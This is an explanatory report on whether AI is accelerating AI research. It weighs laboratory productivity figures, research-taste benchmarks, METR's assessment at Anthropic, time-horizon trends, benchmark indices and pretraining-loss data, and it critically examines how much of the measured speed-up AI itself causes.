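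A laboratory might not notice when it crossed the threshold at which AI self-improvement sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the crossing depends on how strong the feedback is and need not happen at any particular level of ability. Feedback could become self-amplifying before progress visibly sped up, and progress could be rapid for other reasons while the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

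Even a self-sustaining acceleration could stop early if AI improved only some parts of a model. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the total cost falls by only about half. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the model instead of the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and least with new architectures. The result could be a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts AI hasn't improved make up most of the cost.

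### Where AI has research taste

People are most likely to keep doing the tasks that need research taste. The evidence on whether AI is acquiring this taste is mixed, partly because researchers have tested quite different skills under that name.

Anthropic tested whether Claude models could suggest a better next step in an investigation than the one the researcher chose, with another Claude model as the judge. Where the researcher had chosen poorly, the judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. Where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic added these cases to check that the judge did not simply prefer Claude's answers. Each group had fewer than 130 cases, giving each percentage a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

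Together, the two results show that Claude was far from replacing the researcher's judgement. A researcher who always followed its advice would make the better choice more than half the time only if over two thirds of their own decisions were detours (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.5). Claude would be more useful as a second opinion for someone who already suspected that a line of work was going wrong.

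OpenAI's finding that its agents do very little high-level planning is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI measured planning by its share of the text the agents produced, but a decision to drop a project fits in a sentence, while the project's code can run to thousands of lines. OpenAI also didn't report how long people spent helping with the longer tasks. A person who spends 15 minutes helping with a six-hour task gets 24 times as much done per hour of attention, but that falls to three times if they spend two hours.

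AI gets its best results in designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one advanced chip. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions without AI advice, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

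They scored taste by how little computing power a researcher needed to reach a given result. A model that needed 20 chip-hours where the expert needed 40 had twice the expert's taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing power they used, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

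The three-month trend would matter a great deal if it continued and carried over to frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put it into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the probability that improving taste alone would cause a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. But they had chosen the problems themselves, picking ones with quick feedback and easily checked results.

AI does much worse at judging which projects are worth starting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models at other work, scored near chance.

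The scores in *TASTE* have a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which project would succeed. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only an estimated 53% of the time, and Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which people were confident and the scores were far apart. Some of the models' failure may therefore reflect how much people in this field disagree. Still, if taste came automatically with general ability, models as strong as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol should have done clearly better than chance.

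The results of two other tests seem to conflict on which part of planning is hard for AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what each field published in 2026. The models chose the right topics but rarely proposed the specific methods that people went on to use. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals below the human papers, and the gap was largest on chances of success. AI ideas that matched no human paper did worst, so the models were not finding good opportunities that people had missed.

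*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found nearly the reverse in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

The difference may come from what each test required. Naming the topics a field is already working on is easier than finding a better question than a leading scholar's. The models in *IdeaTaste* also had to commit to a method without trying anything, whereas in *TasteVal* they could run an experiment, see it fail and design another. AI seems to have good taste when it can learn from quick results, but much less when it has to judge a project in advance. That is a serious weakness if testing the project would take thousands of chips for months.

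### Whether progress would compound without taste

Anthropic argues that research would speed up even if Claude never acquired good taste, and that the acceleration would also compound on what it calls a "conservative reading" of its evidence. But the acceleration would not necessarily compound if people keep a fixed share of the work. In Tadepalli's model, if the share of tasks left to people stops shrinking, research speed approaches a ceiling and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find.

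The time people spend choosing experiments also understates how much their choices matter, especially when computing power is scarce. Suppose one in five of the experiments people choose is useful, but only one in twenty of those AI chooses. If AI did the choosing, a laboratory with spare chips could make the same progress by running four times as many experiments, but one without them would make only a quarter as much.

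In another estimate, Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace of progress through higher staff productivity would need an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Its staff reported a fourfold uplift, so the required uplift would be about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough.

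If Amdahl's law applied strictly, Anthropic's figure would mean that faster labour speeds up only about half of what determines the pace of progress, so even unlimited labour could at most slightly more than double that pace. Under Redwood Research's guess, the limit would be about 2.7-fold. Neither estimate was meant as a strict limit, because plentiful labour can partly make up for other shortages. But if either limit were roughly right, automating most of the work would not be enough to fit years of progress into months.

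Anthropic's better argument is that when a bottleneck moves, AI can help with the new one. When Claude began to write code faster than people could review it, the company set up an automated Claude reviewer to read every proposed change. In a test on past code, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. This relieves some of the pressure on human reviewers, but they are still needed. Anthropic thinks research taste may also be an ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The rapid gains in *TasteVal* support this for experiments with quick results, but no comparable trend exists yet for choosing which problems to work on.

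People may also keep some tasks that AI could do. At OpenAI, for example, people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If such decisions made up 1% of the original work and the lab never delegated them, the overall speed-up could not exceed 100 times under Amdahl's law, however capable the lab's models became.

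## What the laboratories measure inside their own research

The laboratories can check from their own records how much work AI has taken over. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published counts of the code their staff added, the hours their agents ran and the experiments they started. These counts leave little doubt that AI does a large part of the daily work, but working out how much sooner a better model arrives as a result takes several more steps.

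### Code, experiments and supervision at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code in May 2026. This figure is fairly cautious because Anthropic counts only lines that enter its production codebase and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures saved labour, because a person can spend as long describing and checking a change as they would have spent writing it.

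In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The article reporting this figure elsewhere uses a baseline of 2021 to 2025, which includes a year when output was already rising. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

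Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic would probably not have assigned someone to it for that long, so the work was worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

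Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes what staff ask of it. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. However, the success rate relies on another copy of Claude to judge which sessions succeeded, and staff may bring Claude different problems from month to month.

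Two of the company's experiments have firmer comparisons. One is the training-code test, in which Claude's speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold in a year. Every model starts with the same program and has to pass the same correctness checks, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

The other is the safety experiment in which Claude agents recovered 97% of a performance gap and two people recovered 23%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a computing cost of about $22 an hour. Two people working full time for a week would have worked about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. The experiment therefore shows how much research a laboratory can buy for $18,000, rather than how an agent compares with a person hour for hour. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to production models, which are the ones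 a laboratory needs to improve.

Anthropic's most direct measure of automation is the share of its model research and development that Claude leads while people supervise only at a high level. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Staff probably delegated the easiest work first, though, in which case Claude will take over the remaining work more slowly.

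### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI converts the time its agents run into eight-hour days, whether or not they discover anything. A researcher who keeps three agents busy all day adds three agent-workdays even if all three fail. If a better agent did the same job in half the time, the figure would fall.

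The data come from internal logs and records of how OpenAI allocates its chips, according to a Korean summary, *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026). Unlike a staff survey, they don't depend on what researchers remember or believe. But the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of extra computing power, which was also growing when experiments per researcher reached their record in August. OpenAI wrote that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

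OpenAI followed this with a second set of measurements in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents, without human help, completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing power a day on coding agents. OpenAI evidently values the agents highly, but the chips they occupy can't run experiments at the same time.

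OpenAI sorted its November measures into inputs (such as agent use and researchers' time), the research process, and outputs. The outputs include experiments, lines of code, and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only the index measures whether the models are improving.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

Anthropic's best-known estimate of how much AI helps its researchers comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because some respondents might not have thought the question through.

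To answer such a question, people have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI. METR's trial in early 2025 showed that these estimates can be badly wrong. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on open-source developers' tasks and compared how long similar work took with and without it. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of this to inexperience with AI tools, a problem Anthropic's staff do not have.

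The trial tested early-2025 models, so the slowdown it found is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. Kwa writes that by 2026 METR could no longer run a randomised trial, because developers gained so much from AI and wanted so much to use it. This suggests that the benefit had become real, but it also meant that METR lost the best way to measure it. The developers who gain most are probably the most likely to refuse to work without AI, so a trial with those who remained would probably understate the effect.

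Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about how much more value they created with AI. It distinguished value from speed, meaning how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. A researcher might use AI to build in minutes an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. The speed-up is enormous, but without AI the researcher would have made do with a simple chart, so the gain in value is small. According to Kwa, METR's survey participants put their own gain at around twofold, half of what Anthropic's staff reported.

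Anthropic has also used a staff survey as evidence about safety. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. The reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

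The reviewers also objected that the report concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before then, which could also be dangerous. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the company's case relied on evidence that was not public, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

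### From more code to more research

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in code. He asked how much faster every researcher would have to work, at everything, to be as productive without AI as they now are with it, which he calls serial researcher uplift. This uplift is less than eightfold because researchers also have to think, plan experiments and discuss results.

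In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends on code and on all other work:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and only the amount of code changes, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the middle of the values that the people he asked found reasonable, and he notes that a fuller analysis would vary it. The uplift would be about 1.9 if the share were 30% and about 4.3 if it were 70%.

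Uplift comes out at 2.75 if extra code can't make up for a shortage of other work and 2.91 if it is a good substitute, so the result depends little on this assumption. In the first case, researchers would soon have all the code they could use and would turn to other things. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times faster, which would also free most of their coding time. In the second case, they would spend most of the day coding, and a roughly fivefold speed-up would be enough.

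Kwa then allowed for the likelihood that AI helps most with low-stakes code, which lowered the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also be wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code had become 1.83 times as long to do the same work, the eightfold rise would shrink to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

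He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and within two quarters it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times. The later models did not seem much wordier than the earlier ones.

Code that works but hardly matters is harder to allow for. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams the dependencies among a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. His model assumes that researchers divide their time to best advance research, but they may instead write more code because AI has made it fun.

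Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Other METR researchers disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. AI could also raise the total by helping with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model's estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even researchers who work four times as fast don't make AI progress four times as fast, because they share a limited supply of chips and because some progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research estimated the size of both effects after Anthropic published the fourfold figure. It assumed that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, and that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress while larger training runs account for the rest. With the growth of computing power unchanged,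 that gives:

speed of progress = ⅔ × (labour speed-up)^0.55 + ⅓

The table applies this formula to several estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up | Algorithm research | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's own guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's March poll | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
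| Needed to double progress | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the fourfold figure was true in this sense. If it were, progress would already be close to twice its old pace, and Redwood Research would have cut its median estimate of the time until AI could automate coding from four years to about 1.3. Part of its critique was that "four times as productive" is ambiguous. The phrase might mean that AI is worth as much as making every employee work four times as fast, or as hiring four times as many people, which helps much less. It might also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, but this counts work that nobody would have done by hand, such as building extra dashboards.

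Redwood Research also uses its formula to dispute Anthropic's figure of a 40-fold uplift to double overall progress, putting the requirement at about fivefold instead. It thinks the AI Futures Project's forecasting model would give about 8. The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Redwood Research considered values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which give required uplifts from 21 down to 3.7. A result of 40 requires an exponent of about 0.25, so Anthropic was assuming that labour matters very little, using the figure loosely, or relying on an unpublished model. Redwood Research suggested that 40 might be the answer staff would give to a rough poll by the time progress had doubled.

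In November, Cotra estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a tenfold speed-up in research labour. She reasoned that without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that increase, or four- to ninefold. Redwood Research's formula gives the initial effect of a speed-up, but faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra argued that after some months, the uplift would therefore have to be larger to maintain the same pace.

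If overall progress doubles with only a small uplift from AI, the existing uplift is already having a large effect. If doubling requires a large uplift, AI has to transform research work and make researchers dramatically faster first. For this reason, Kwa worried about a threshold that depends on doubling. He estimated that even doubling the speed of research alone would take an uplift of about 3.5, by which point AI would have automated more than 90% of coding.

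### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Another approach is to measure the models themselves, including those that only a laboratory's staff can use. A small METR team did this at Anthropic's invitation between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They did not run their own tests on the unreleased models. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

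The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. To put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones, METR used the date when most employees gained access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

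That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the test questions, most of which fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

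A one-time jump could explain part of the change. Mythos models are larger than the earlier Opus models, and a larger model can score higher even if researchers aren't making discoveries any faster. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data quite well. A jump alone is less plausible, because scores kept rising quickly afterward with the newer unreleased models.

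METR combined the benchmarks with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result applies to open-ended work.

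Anthropic was slower to reach this conclusion, at least in public. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, it described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

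The result was higher than several outsiders had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect AI to become good enough at research in 2027 that a company would prefer it to the best human team, unless companies deliberately slow down.

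### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Improvement may have sped up for reasons other than AI. Anthropic also hired people and bought chips, and researchers may have found an unusually productive line of work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was twice as fast overall, that share would mean AI alone made it roughly 1.8 times as fast, although Lifland and colleagues calculate 1.7.

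METR describes the 80% as a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but AI now let them try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the largest cause. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra noted that this is close to the tenfold uplift she thinks a doubling requires. The match is weaker support than it looks, because her figure is very uncertain and staff could easily overestimate their own speed, as the open-source developers did. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

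Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check. He agreed with many of its conclusions, writing that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

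METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks the assessment rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits progress, since more labour had already made progress about twice as fast without reaching that limit. The assessment doesn't rule out a shortage of chips at higher speeds. It also doesn't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing, because Anthropic's were still growing while METR was measuring.

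Davidson also pointed out that the faster progress needs explaining even if AI contributed little labour. In that case, each unit of research effort must have produced more improvement than he had thought, which would strengthen the later part of the loop, where research effort turns into better models. He concluded that full automation of AI research was considerably closer than he had believed, but he only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that it would set off an intelligence explosion.

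## Whether AI progress has in fact accelerated

The labs' internal records mostly show how much of their work AI does. If that work speeds up research, models should also be improving faster. Three measures track models over several years: the length of the tasks they can finish, their combined benchmark scores, and how well they predict text. All three began improving faster, but at different times.

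### What an explosion would look like in data

On a logarithmic chart, where every doubling is the same step up, exponential growth is a straight line. In an explosion, each doubling would take less time than the last, so the line would keep bending upwards. A single unusually large model would lift the line once without changing its slope. A lasting change of method could make the line steeper once, after which it would be straight again.

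Even sustained acceleration in AI progress is evidence of self-improvement only if the growth of chips and staff has not also sped up. A laboratory that starts buying chips more quickly will probably improve more quickly, whether people or AI systems do the research.

A one-time speedup and a continuing acceleration are hard to tell apart early on. If two doublings take seven months each and the next two take three and a half, all four take 21 months. If the first takes seven months and each one after that takes 75% as long as the one before, four take about 19 months. METR's time horizons typically have an error of one doubling in either direction, which would hide the difference.

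Some measures would also accelerate even if the pace of research stayed the same. METR (2026) says there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, in which case the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software and research tasks, then runs each model about eight times on every task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as:

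chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time people take, and models usually finish much faster, so it is not how long the model can work alone.

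METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It added that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but based this on only six data points. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports a later update that put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Tadepalli's figure of 131 days, or 4.3 months, covers the period since 2023. Each estimate depends on a small number of models, so the choice of starting year noticeably changes the result.

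Forecasts depend heavily on the rate. Going from a 16-hour horizon to 167 hours, a month of human work, takes 3.4 doublings, or about a year at the newer rate and two years at the old one.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by half, every horizon would be too long by half, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human timings in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

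An error that affected only long tasks would be more serious. No one has been timed completing most of METR's longer tasks, so the task lengths are estimates. METR has acknowledged that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

Multiplying a task's length by ten doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have made progress look faster while models were passing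 through that range, but the best models are now well beyond it.

METR has few tasks long enough to test the most capable models. In March 2026 it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Tokenfeed, only five of the 228 tasks were long enough to test such a model. The upper end of the interval is 6.5 times the lower end, equivalent to about nine months of progress at the newer rate, so this result alone can't show whether the trend is changing.

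METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

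This pattern fits a rival explanation for the faster trend, which is that some of the growth may come from more practice at tasks a computer can grade. Laboratories can train models on any such task by reinforcement learning, and most of METR's tasks are of this kind. In one of its *Notes* from March 2026, METR estimated that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in the SWE-bench coding benchmark. Such a gap between test results and useful work makes models look better than they are, but it makes the trend too steep only if it is widening.

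### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks so that it does not depend on one set of tasks. The best score on the index began rising about 90% faster around April 2024. Since September 2024 it has risen about 14 points a year, which implies about seven a year before the change. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, a laboratory that tripled the efficiency of its algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would gain about seven points.

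Epoch AI links the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. Over a few months, laboratories began using more reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power to answer each question, and training them to write out their reasoning. A separate measure based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. This suggests that the new training methods caused much of the speed-up elsewhere.

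AI's help with research is an unlikely cause of the 2024 acceleration. The commenter Popst points out that the acceleration came at least 18 months before coding models were good enough to help laboratory staff much. He also thinks it may be temporary, because laboratories were expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of a laboratory's training compute, two tenfold increases would make it as large as the laboratory's entire original training compute. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the total budget.

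Anthropic's later acceleration is harder to explain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that OpenAI's models produced the 2024 change, while Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress had about doubled once, and its trend was roughly straight before and after. He asked why large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI, could not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

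If he is right, METR's measurement of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is sound but is much weaker evidence of AI doing research. METR had access to internal evidence suggesting that AI caused the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't use it to choose between the explanations.

The leading score can also accelerate when no company does. Anthropic was improving faster than OpenAI before and after their respective changes, so the overall trend became steeper when Anthropic took the lead. Todd found a similar effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it rose.

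In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, which was ahead of the trend since 2024. It beat the previous best by five points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. Two models above the trend could be the start of another acceleration, but they could also reflect Anthropic's steeper trend or two unusually large improvements.

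Claude Mythos Preview prompted a similar argument in April, because its larger size may have given Anthropic a one-off jump in scores. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's trend since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, the figure that dprkay used. If size were the only cause of the faster trend, growth should have returned to about 15 points a year after the jump, but unreleased models kept improving faster than that. There are too few public data points to tell how much of the change came from the jump.

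### How well models predict text

Reinforcement learning can't explain a change in the third series, because that series measures models before that stage of training. During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads "I really like" when the next word is "chocolate". Researchers calculate *pretraining loss* by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, so lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI calls the same number log-perplexity.

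In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI, because other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pre-training produces. Overfeed.news, in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), reported losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively (e^−loss).

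Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and just under one year at the second.

Scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would lead one to expect the opposite. In their usual form:

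loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

C is computing power, a and α are constants, and the floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. If that loss is 0.60 and the fraction is one tenth, three successive tenfold increases lower the loss by 0.060, 0.054 and 0.049. If a laboratory's computing power grew at a steady rate, its loss would fall more slowly each year, so OpenAI must have greatly increased its training runs, found much better methods or data, or done both.

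OpenAI's chart has release dates on its horizontal axis, not computing power, so outsiders can't separate these causes. Raschka said he would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute.

One plausible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied the ideas its researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. GPT-6.2 came about five or six months after Spud, enough time for a large training run of three to four months.

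Results for older models support this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. Some of the 2026 improvement therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached by building a larger model. The catching-up explanation is weaker for the newest models, which scored well beyond GPT-4.5.

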